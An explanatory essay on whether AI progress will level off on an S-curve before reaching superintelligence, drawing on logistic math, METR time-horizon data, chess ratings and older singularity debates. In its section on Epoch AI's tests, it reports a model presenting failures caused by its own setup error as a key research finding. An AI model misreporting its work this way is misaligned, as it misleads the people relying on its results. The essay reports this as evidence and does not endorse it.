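# Whether superintelligence can arrive before AI progress levels off, and why unlikely scenarios can still merit preparation

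## What is an S-curve, and what does the argument claim?

An S-curve is a pattern of growth that starts slowly, speeds up, and slows again as it approaches a limit. Biologists use it to describe how populations grow, and economists and engineers use it to describe how technologies improve and spread. Some people argue that AI progress will also level off, as all growth eventually does, and that this will happen before AI becomes superhuman. Others reply that nobody knows where the limit is, so AI could far surpass human ability before progress levels off, and that even a small chance of this is reason enough to prepare. This reply makes one claim about growth and another about how to act under uncertainty, and either could be wrong even if the other is right.

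### The curve and its formula

An epidemic is a simple example of an S-curve. Suppose that in a town of 10,000 people, everyone who catches a disease stays infectious. Each new case requires an infected person to meet a healthy one, so the rate of spread is proportional to the number of infected people times the number of healthy people. That product is about one million when 100 people are infected, 25 million when 5,000 are infected, and about one million again when 9,900 are infected, because few healthy people remain. The disease therefore spreads about 25 times faster at the halfway point than when 100 or 9,900 people are infected, and a graph of total cases over time looks like a stretched letter S.

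The standard formula for such a path is the logistic function, which is why people also call the S-curve a logistic curve, or a sigmoid:

h(t) = K / (1 + exp(−g(t − t0)))

Here h(t) is the level at time t, either total cases or some measure of what AI can do. K is the ceiling, where the curve flattens. The inflection point, t0, is the time when absolute growth is fastest, and on a logistic curve the level is then exactly half the ceiling. The early growth rate is g. If g is 0.5 a year, the level at first doubles about every 1.4 years. The curve is almost identical to an exponential long before t0, and it settles at K long after t0 as the exponential term shrinks towards zero. The plateau is the period after t0 when further gains become small.

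For AI, h could stand for capability (what the systems can do), inputs (such as chips, electricity, training data and researchers' time) or adoption (how many people and firms use the systems). These need not flatten together. A company can run short of data while better algorithms keep improving its models, and a model can gain users for years after its abilities stop growing. The argument about superhuman AI concerns capability.

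Capability is also the hardest of these to measure. No test score can exceed 100%, so scores flatten as models approach a perfect mark, even if their underlying ability keeps improving. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how researchers replace each saturated test with a harder one, which makes it difficult to compare models over long periods.

One measure without a built-in maximum is the time horizon: the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes half the time. The evaluator METR devised it. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR first records how long human experts take on a set of tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's results, predicting the chance of success from the human time, and reads off the task length at which that chance is 50%. (The fitted curve is also logistic, but it describes one model's success across tasks of different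 lengths and has nothing to do with growth over time.)

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique, gives GPT-4 a time horizon of about 4 minutes by this method, but stresses that the number is tied to a particular suite of software tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A time horizon is measured in the minutes or hours of human labour an AI could replace, and METR (2026) warns against reading it as the time an AI can work alone.

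An AI with a long time horizon in software is still some way from superintelligence, which here means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Chess programs have beaten every human for decades, but their superhuman ability is limited to chess.

### The missing premise

Sceptics argue that no real process grows exponentially for ever, so AI capability, which is growing exponentially now, will eventually flatten. From this they conclude that it will flatten before it becomes superhuman. The argument has current defenders. For example, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits a sigmoid to METR's data and projects a plateau in the near future.

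Even if everything up to the final step is correct, that step needs the further premise that the ceiling K lies below S, the level at which AI counts as superintelligent. Every S-curve has a ceiling, but the shape alone does not determine how high that ceiling is relative to human ability.

The formula makes the condition exact. Setting h(t) equal to S and solving for t gives the moment of crossing:

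t = t0 + (1/g) ln(S / (K − S))

The curve reaches S at a definite date if K is greater than S. Otherwise, the logarithm is undefined and the curve never reaches S. When S is less than half of K, the fraction inside the logarithm is below 1, so the logarithm is negative and the curve reaches S before the inflection point, while absolute growth is still speeding up. When S is between half of K and K, the curve reaches S after the inflection point, as growth slows towards the plateau.

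Suppose S is 100 in arbitrary units and g is 0.5 a year. Three curves start at a level of about 1 in year 0 and have different ceilings.

| Ceiling K | Inflection point | S reached | Growth at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | year 12.0 | year 9.8, before the inflection point | 37.5 units a year |
| 120 | year 9.6 | year 12.8, after the inflection point | 8.3 units a year |
| 80 | year 8.8 | never | none |

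After four years the curves are at 7.3, 7.0 and 6.8, which would be hard to tell apart with noisy measurements. By year 13 they are at 250, 102 and 71. If the ceiling K is 101, only just above S, the curve does not reach S until about year 18. A sceptic can therefore make a useful point without putting the ceiling below S, because a ceiling slightly above it would leave far more time to prepare.

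### From a possible event to a reason to prepare

Showing that the sceptic's inference has a gap does not show that anyone should do anything. The second half of the reply needs premises of its own:

1. AI may become superintelligent before its progress levels off.
2. If it does, the stakes are very large.
3. Preparation in advance would make the outcome better.
4. That preparation costs less than it is expected to save.

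If all four hold, preparing is worthwhile even for someone who thinks the event unlikely.

The growth argument bears only on premise 1, and it supports only the word "may". Not knowing K isn't evidence that K is high, and a person could accept all the algebra above and still put the probability of superintelligence this century at one in a thousand. Premise 3 can fail by itself, as it would for an asteroid too large to deflect. Premise 4 depends on the probability, because the expected saving shrinks as the event becomes less likely while the cost of preparing stays the same. A cheap precaution may therefore be worth taking at a probability too low to justify an expensive one.

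### Earlier versions of the dispute

Both halves are older than today's AI systems. They developed around the idea of the "singularity", a supposed future point at which technological change becomes so fast that it breaks with all earlier history. The inventor Ray Kurzweil did most to popularise the idea, and the physicist Theodore Modis became one of its most persistent critics. His simplest objection, given in *There Will Be No Singularity* (Modis, 2011), is that every exponential that represents a real growth process is part of some logistic curve.

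In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) tried to supply the missing premise, unlike many who repeat that point. He asked how much growth remains once an exponential starts to look explosive. When a logistic curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the exponential it began as is 15% above the curve, and he took that as the point where the two are no longer easy to confuse. The ceiling is then only about 7 times higher. He also looked at cumulative oil production in the United States, which stood at about 7% of its eventual ceiling by the early 1930s, when cars had replaced nearly all horses. That left room to grow by a factor of 14. He concluded that growth of that size would not be alarming.

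The weak point is his assumption that a process below a tenth of its final size cannot seriously affect society. He defends it with the example of a tree seedling, which a rabbit can still eat. But AI's effect depends on what it can do compared with people, and a system could match most office workers at a tenth of its ceiling or at a millionth. A growth factor also can't settle the question unless we know where S is. If an AI's time horizon were one working week, fourteen times that would be more than three months, and the dispute is about whether that should worry anyone.

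The same chapter illustrates how little an S-curve's shape reveals about its height. Modis fits an S-curve to world population since 1900 and finds growth already slowing towards a limit. He then fits one to the whole period since the time of Christ and gets a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people around 2700, compared with about six billion alive in 2000. He puts the uncertainty at up to 75% either way.

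Kurzweil (2001) had anticipated the general objection in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He cited the textbook case of rabbits in Australia, which multiply until food and space run out, and agreed that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, was an S-curve that would end by 2019. His claim was about computing power per dollar, which had kept growing as one technology replaced another. In a reply published alongside Modis's chapter, he objected that most of its examples were irrelevant. He wrote that the number of internet users must obviously saturate but the power of the machines need not, and he calculated that physics allowed that power to increase by a further factor of trillions.

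Modis's answer was that a chain of small S-curves sits inside a larger S-curve, which also saturates. Both men can be right, since a curve with a limit trillions of times higher is still an S-curve. They were also measuring different things. The number of internet users reflects adoption, while computing power per dollar is an input. Kurzweil called hardware necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence, so his trend doesn't show where the ceiling on capability is either. The writer Vernor Vinge, commenting on the same chapter, came closest to the real issue. He asked what level of computation and software would be enough for superhuman intelligence (S in the notation used here) and whether progress would reach it, which depends on the ceiling, K.

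In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued that there will be human-level AI, then AI beyond the human level, and then superintelligence, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban intervenes. He defined superintelligence as AI at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The step to superintelligence relies on automated AI research, in which each generation of systems designs a better one. This works only if a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

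Chalmers called diminishing returns "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle" to this process. In his example, a 10% improvement leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if this continues forever, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. He thought this outcome less likely than proportionate or growing gains, pointing to how much more Alan Turing could design than an average person despite a fairly small difference in ability. This example is suggestive, but one comparison between humans cannot establish how returns behave far above human ability. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, later argued that Chalmers had not overcome the case for scepticism and that the hypothesis rests on implausible assumptions about growth.

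Chalmers also noted that an explosion on one scale of intelligence can disappear on another, such as a logarithmic one. Changing the scale doesn't affect whether K exceeds S, as long as the new scale keeps levels in the same order, but it can move the inflection point. Whether superintelligence arrives before the inflection point therefore depends partly on the chosen measure.

Chalmers wrote that if there is "even a small chance" of a singularity, people would do well to consider what forms it might take and whether they can influence the result. This is an early, modest version of the argument's second half. He asserted that the stakes are enormous but left open whether preparation would help. He recommended little more than hard thinking, which takes so few resources that premise 4 is easy to defend, though larger programmes of preparation would need more justification.

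By 2026 sceptics had reduced their side of the exchange to a slogan, "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids". Scott Alexander criticised it in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He imagines a graph of AI capabilities heading for a line marked "High", and an opponent who redraws it so that it levels off just below the line. Alexander accepts that the slogan is true and gives the airspeed record as an example. The record rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. That is nearly three times the speed of sound at sea level, so it levelled off only after passing a threshold that had once looked formidable. Alexander objects to assuming that a trend which must flatten someday will do so at the moment an analyst looks at it, and he lists forecasters who made that mistake.

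Alexander then puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that AI will never reach some frightening level. They should either produce a model of what drives progress, such as data-centre construction and better algorithms, or explain why a trend they do not understand should stop soon instead of lasting about as long again as it already has. This is a reasonable demand to make of someone who says "never", but anyone who is sure that AI will reach S should likewise explain where the ceiling is. The case for preparing does not require certainty either way, but it does require a probability, and showing that the slogan is not a proof does not provide one.

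## Would the curve flatten near human level?

Sceptics about superintelligence usually argue that AI will level off near human ability, because people are the most capable general thinkers anyone knows of and today's AI models learned most of what they know from human writing. If they are right, AI will never reach superintelligence, however fast it seems to be improving now.

### Limits that apply only to brains

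Human intelligence stopped growing where it did partly for reasons unrelated to thinking. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's birth canal. The adult brain uses about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of a resting body's energy, and a much larger one would have required food that our ancestors often lacked. Neurons are also slow. They fire between 1 and 100 times a second, according to a commenter under *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that argues for a ceiling near human level. A computer chip completes billions of cycles per second.

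None of these limits apply to machines. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains, and its owner can build another. A company can copy a trained model onto thousands of machines, while each new surgeon takes more than a decade to train. AISafety.info, a website that publishes introductions to AI safety, compares intelligence to physical size. Things in the universe vary enormously in size, and human intelligence may likewise occupy a small part of the possible range, in which case AI would pass through that part quickly. This is only an analogy, and nobody has measured the range of possible intelligence.

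Removing a brain's limits doesn't automatically produce better thinking, though. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. A million copies of an average mind may do a great deal of average work without having any idea the original couldn't have had. Copying and speed help most when someone can tell the good ideas from the bad ones, which is easy in some fields and very hard in others.

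### What happened in chess

Chess has the longest record of machines approaching the best humans and then passing them. Players have an Elo rating, which goes up when they win and down when they lose, and the gap between two ratings predicts how they will do against each other:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the gap, and E is the stronger player's average score per game, with a draw worth half a point. A gap of 200 points gives an average of 0.76, and a gap of 400 gives 0.91.

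| Year | Player | Approximate rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Belle, the first program to become a US master | 2,250 |
| 1988 | Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue | 2,550 |
| 1997 | Garry Kasparov, world champion | 2,800 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue, judging by its match with Kasparov | 2,850 |
| 2014 | Magnus Carlsen, at his peak | 2,880 |
| Today | Stockfish, a free chess engine | 3,600 or more |

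Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½. Under the rating formula, that score implies a gap of about 58 points, though six games are a very small sample. Today's engines run on a laptop and are rated some 700 points above Carlsen's peak. At that gap, he could expect to score between one and two points in a hundred games. Engine ratings come mostly from games against other engines, so they are not exactly comparable with human ratings, but even if they are 200 points too high, he would score only about five.

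Progress in computer chess did not level off at human level. Programs gained about 43 rating points a year between 1983 and 1997 and have gained about 26 a year since, so the climb has slowed, but gradually and far above Kasparov's level. AISafety.info points out that in both chess and Go, machines took only years to go from matching the best players to no longer benefiting from human input. Perfect play does set a ceiling in chess, and the top engines may be close to it. They draw so often from the normal starting position that organisers of engine tournaments make them begin from lopsided ones. If the engines are near the ceiling, this S-curve is flattening several hundred points above the best human.

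Chess is also easier for AI to improve at than most human activities, because a program can play millions of games against itself and the rules immediately determine who won.

### The case for a ceiling near human knowledge

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* puts the ceiling at about the level of human knowledge, "give or take a magnitude". It argues that a model is limited by what it can learn from. Someone with an IQ of 150 who grows up in a rainforest will become very good at identifying plants but will not suddenly discover quantum physics. Similarly, once a model has absorbed the books and the internet, it must produce new knowledge, which usually takes experiments. An AI might propose an excellent drug overnight and still wait years for the clinical trial. Discoveries are also getting harder. In drug development, each new drug takes exponentially more effort to find than the last,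 a pattern known as Eroom's law (Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards).

According to the post, simulation cannot get around this, because a simulated world contains only what its makers already know. Chess, Go and the video game StarCraft are exceptions because the simulated game is the real game.

The post's last argument is that the world is hard to predict, however clever the predictor. Its example is the weather. If small errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements 1,000 times more precise would extend the forecast by only 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000. In a field like this, the problem gets harder much faster than ability improves.

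These obstacles are real, and shortages of data, chips or money could slow AI down by themselves, but they don't show that the ceiling is near human level. Unpredictability limits people as well as machines. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the possibilities by about 35. No engine can search to the end of the game, but Deep Blue could still beat Kasparov because it searched further ahead than he did.

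The post's upper limit is also higher than it sounds. Its author describes the likely limit as a very intelligent person who somehow keeps all of human knowledge in their head. No such person has ever lived, and someone who knew all of medicine, law, engineering and mathematics, and noticed the links between them, would outperform the best specialists at a great many tasks and might well count as superintelligent. The post argues more convincingly that the last steps towards this level will take much longer than the first and that nothing will overpower humanity overnight.

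Collective knowledge supports the sceptic's case in another way. A second commenter on the post observed that getting from identifying plants to quantum physics took many generations, a growing population, new observations and a lot of testing. An AI could outthink every individual physicist and still add little to physics if progress there depends on thousands of people and very expensive instruments. The point at which AI outperforms human science as a whole could therefore lie much further up the curve than the point at which it outperforms the best individual.

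The author concedes that the part about algorithms is the weakest. A brain learns on very little power while AI companies need server farms, so large efficiency gains must be possible. But the author suspects that evolution did much of the brain's training in advance, which would make the brain a poor guide to how efficiently a machine could learn from scratch. The commenter who raised the speed of neurons accepted that growth would follow a sigmoid but expected it to flatten far above human level.

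### Lambert's uneven ceiling

A newer sceptical argument does not rely on a single ceiling. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert (2026) predicts that models will be superhuman at engineering large computer clusters within a few years. Much of that work can be measured by a number, such as training speed per chip or cost per answer, and AI agents can keep adjusting a system until the number improves. He also thinks it reasonable to expect AI to automate pretraining research, at least model design and data selection, in two to three years.

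Lambert doubts that this leads to general superintelligence. Easier engineering makes experiments cheaper, but he thinks it "will not make our models dramatically different in nature". Good ideas would then be scarcer than good execution. He expects much of the near-term gain to come from running existing kinds of model with more computing power. He also thinks companies will run out of easy efficiency savings within a few years. He thinks AI may never become superhuman in economically valuable ways outside mathematics and coding. He expects many discoveries in biology and chemistry that connect separate subfields, because models are already superhuman at searching the literature. He leaves open whether that would start a new era of science or only speed up the present one.

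Lambert also suggests why so many leading researchers expect AI to surpass them soon. They see its engineering ability accelerating every day at work, and he suspects that they extend the trend to research as a whole. This is a guess about their reasoning, but his own prediction can be tested. If he is right, AI should be much better at work with checkable answers than at work without them, and should remain so.

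### Mathematics passed the human level

Models' mathematical ability did not level off near that of experts. The newsletter Latent Space reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems from the research group Epoch AI. A score that high mostly shows that the test can no longer measure much further progress, so problems that no human had solved are better evidence. OpenAI states in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model had already helped to solve some long-open problems.

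The most famous example came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove this 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. In an account quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, he says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. A 76,000-line version followed within the week.

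This is strong evidence against one form of the low-ceiling argument. Claude learned from human mathematics, which did not contain this proof, so the training data did not set the limit on what it could produce. It is weaker evidence about ceilings elsewhere. A mathematician steered the early work, so the proof does not show what Claude would have done alone. Mathematics also resembles chess in the way that matters most to the sceptic, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. The forum post had already exempted fields where the simulation is the real thing, though its author did not foresee that these would include mathematics, one of the hardest subjects people study.

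### Judgment still trails

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks without a checkable answer. The time horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months on checkable tasks, but that trend did not hold on tasks that required judgment.

In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. But work by newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", a large change from the "clearly below the bar" verdict a year earlier.

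In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. METR (2026) already had a test of this kind, called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which it used when it assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes the test material as 287 philosophical positions and 763 critiques of them by human writers. A human rater scores each critique from 0 to 1 on seven qualities, including strength, clarity and correctness. The model scores the same qualities, and the test penalizes each difference from the human's scores, with half of the weight on overall quality.

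Such a test can show that a model is worse than people but not that it is better, because a model that spotted a flaw the rater had missed would lose points for it. Scores will therefore flatten at the human level whatever happens to the underlying ability. For now, they are still rising. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) found that newer models generally judge such critiques better than older ones from the same company, and that they typically fail by reaching a wrong conclusion without thinking much.

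The same contrast can appear within a single model. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays two of METR's caveats about the November results. The human completion times are mostly estimates, and there are too few judgment tasks to predict how fast models will improve on them. Faisal also reports a calculation by the writer Ramez Naam, based on internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At an 80% success rate, models could complete real workplace tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives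 figures 33 and 41 times higher, and by Naam's count the gap has roughly tripled since June. If that is right, models are improving faster on work with checkable answers than on ordinary work, much as Lambert would expect.

### Epoch AI's test on its own jobs

Epoch AI tested the models on its own staff's work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the output against the standards it applies to employees, so a score of 100% would mean it could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%.

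Despite the 65% average, Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A careful junior researcher might set the limit too low but would probably not present the resulting failures as a finding.

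*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six recent models, and again none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

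If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model gained 17 points from one version to the next while OpenAI's gained nothing. Two rounds are too few to establish a trend, but they show no sign of a common ceiling. Epoch also drops tasks that models already do well. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. The remaining tasks are those where people are still ahead, so "none met the standard" applies to a shrinking part of the job.

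*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) illustrates the missing judgment. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He thought the finished website would have taken people months, and he found no major errors in it. But the first version was accurate and joyless, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but it identified none of them on its own. He wondered whether he had failed to say what he wanted. This was one user's unscored trial, though it fits Epoch's finding that models rely on first attempts.

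### Why checkable answers matter so much

Much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding comes from reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For a proof or a piece of code, the grader can be a program, which is fast, cheap to run and very reliable. The program can check a solution without being able to produce one. It can reward a solution that no human would have found, so human ability doesn't limit what the model learns.

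A checker also helps after training. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts. If it makes 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%, and the checker can pick out a correct one. Without a checker, someone has to recognise a correct attempt among hundreds of plausible failures, which takes the judgment that the model lacks.

People grade most open-ended work in training, which pushes a model towards what they approve of. Training stops helping once the work is better than the graders can recognise. That limit is somewhat above what they could do themselves, since an editor can improve a novel she could never have written, but it still depends on human ability. Replacing the human graders with models doesn't yet solve the problem. Hong reports that in Epoch's November test, models preferred their own output to better human work,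 so a model trained on such judgments would learn to repeat its own faults.

The boundary between the two kinds of work can move. Whether a business makes money or a research direction succeeds can be checked, but only slowly and at great expense. Lambert himself describes many of the practice tasks that AI companies buy for reinforcement learning as poor and clearly fixable, which suggests that some current weaknesses reflect bad training material more than any deep limit. Skills that models learn on checkable tasks may also carry over to other tasks. Newsroom America reports that MIT Technology Review regards the extent of this transfer as the central question. The improvement on METR's design task suggests some transfer, but training aimed at judgment itself could also have produced it.

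### Narrow superhuman ability and superintelligence

If each kind of work has its own curve, superintelligence depends on the slower curves, because it has to cover nearly all cognitive tasks. A model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't tell a key finding from a setup error would not be superintelligent. A plateau near human level in only a few broad skills, such as choosing what to work on or noticing that a result makes no sense, would prevent superintelligence. The 2026 evidence shows that models trail people in those skills, but not that they have stopped improving, and some of the tests could not detect superhuman judgment if it existed.

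The curves may also affect one another. AI that is superhuman at the checkable parts of AI research could speed up work on the uncheckable parts, and today's gap between the two would then be a poor guide to the eventual ceiling. Lambert argues that making engineering easier will not supply the missing ideas. Both views fit the results so far, because models have only recently become good enough at engineering for anyone to test them.

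Narrow superhuman ability can also be dangerous by itself. The outcome of a hacking attempt can be checked, because the attack either works or fails, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. Someone confident that AI judgment will level off below ours still has reason to prepare for machines that are far better than people at finding and using security flaws.

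## Can the data show when the curve will flatten?

A logistic curve has a ceiling, so its percentage growth slows from the start, though only slightly at first. Someone who measured AI progress precisely enough could detect that slowdown, calculate the ceiling and settle the dispute years in advance. Existing measurements are far too rough for this, and the best-known attempt to find AI's inflection point soon ran into problems.

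### How faint the early signs are

On a logistic curve, the proportional growth rate (growth as a share of the current level) is:

growth rate = g(1 − h/K)

The growth rate starts close to g and falls toward zero as the level h approaches the ceiling K. Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every 4 months at first.

| Share of ceiling reached | Doubling time at that moment | Time left until inflection point |
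|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.04 months | 27 months |
| 10% | 4.4 months | 13 months |
| 25% | 5.3 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 8 months | none |

When the curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, the doubling time has grown by only about two weeks, and the level is just 10% below where an unlimited exponential would be. Yet the inflection point is little more than a year away.

METR's data cannot resolve a difference that small. *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision of METR's estimates, puts the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days (3.5 to 5.3 months). That range is consistent with almost everything in the first three rows of the table.

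Calculating the ceiling is harder still. Suppose the true ceiling is 100 and three readings, taken four months apart, are 2.70, 5.26 and 10.0. Three exact points determine a logistic curve, and these give the right ceiling. But if the last reading is 5% too low, at 9.5, the same calculation puts the ceiling at about 34 and the inflection point five months after that reading. If it is 5% too high, at 10.5, no logistic curve fits the three points, because the percentage growth rate appears to be rising.

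More readings help, especially from later in the curve. In 1994 Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis fitted about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data to see how large the errors were. Their rule of thumb was that if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one nine times out of ten. METR's readings are much less accurate than that, and people disagree about whether they cover half the curve.

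### METR's time horizons

In its first series, published in March 2025, METR plotted the time horizons of leading models against their release dates. The points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means the growth was exponential. The horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. METR predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

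The January 2026 revision increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The table shows some of its estimates, along with a later one for Claude Opus 4.6 reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
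| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen towards the end because fewer of the tasks were still hard enough for the models to fail. METR had also measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

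The doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. The proportional growth rate therefore rose, which never happens on a single logistic curve. But some of that acceleration came from the choice of tasks. With METR's older set, the last two figures were 165 and 109 days. Changing the tasks shortened the measured doubling times by about 20%, a larger effect than the slowdown a logistic curve would show at a tenth of its ceiling.

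The doubling time is still more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make all the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. That error would raise or lower the whole trend line without changing its slope. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by a little over four months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that could also change the slope.

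### A plateau projected from the same data

In February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania challenged METR's exponential in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a sigmoid to METR's estimates for 15 models, each the best of its time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper. METR had also fitted a sigmoid to slightly earlier data and found an inflection point far in the future.

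The date implies a rough ceiling, which is twice the level at the inflection point. In the series that Ge and colleagues used, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. The level at the inflection point was therefore about 100 minutes, so the ceiling was a little over three hours.

The two teams got different answers partly because they measured errors differently. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% miss counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to the raw number of minutes, where a 20% miss is about 1 minute for GPT-4 and 35 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Since the method squares the errors, that miss counts about a thousand times as much for the newer model. The last few models therefore almost entirely determine the shape of the curve. Over that short stretch, the horizon in minutes rose roughly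 in a straight line. The middle of a sigmoid is also nearly straight, so the curve fitted well.

Measured in raw minutes, the sigmoid's typical error was about 5 minutes, against 18 for METR's exponential. The comparison was unfair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, because they chose their curve to minimize this error and METR did not.

They also offered a reason to expect a plateau. Their second model splits AI capability into two parts:

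horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability a model gets from its size and training data. "Reasoning" is the ability it gets from further training to work through problems step by step, a kind of training OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024. The reasoning term is zero for models without that training. The two γs set how much each part contributes, and each part follows its own sigmoid. In the fitted model, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. On this account, gains from scaling were slowing just as reasoning became the main source of progress, which made two S-curves look like a single exponential.

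A theorem in the paper describes what happens when several sigmoids, evenly spaced in time, are multiplied together. Two technologies that would each double capability every 8 months on their own double it every 4 months together. Once the first levels off, the doubling time returns to 8 months, and once the second does, growth stops. More technologies add more stages, but growth still stops eventually unless somebody invents another one.

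In the theorem, however, every technology is growing from the start, so proportional growth can only slow down. Growth in METR's series sped up, and the fitted model can reproduce this only because its reasoning term switches on partway through. A new technology arriving late therefore keeps the curve rising, and the theorem gives no way to predict when the next one will come. Ge and colleagues make a similar point, leaving it to experts in the field to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is likely.

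They also acknowledged that they had tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, that their model had more adjustable parameters than METR's, and that they had not shown that the two parts of capability multiply. They considered continued exponential growth plausible and said they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a rigorous one of their own.

### What later models did

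There was evidence against the single sigmoid before the paper came out. METR had measured Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes on the older tasks, well above the curve's ceiling of about 200 minutes. That result alone proved little, because its confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. The result for Opus 4.6 was stronger evidence, since the lower end of its interval was 5.3 hours (318 minutes). That is above the ceiling even if the ceiling is raised by 55%, the amount GPT-5's measured horizon rose when METR changed the tasks.

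The two-part model's projection held up a little longer. It stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found that the horizon on checkable tasks was still doubling about every 3.6 months. They also found that public models had reached up to 27 hours, about eight times the single sigmoid's ceiling, on a new and harder set of tasks.

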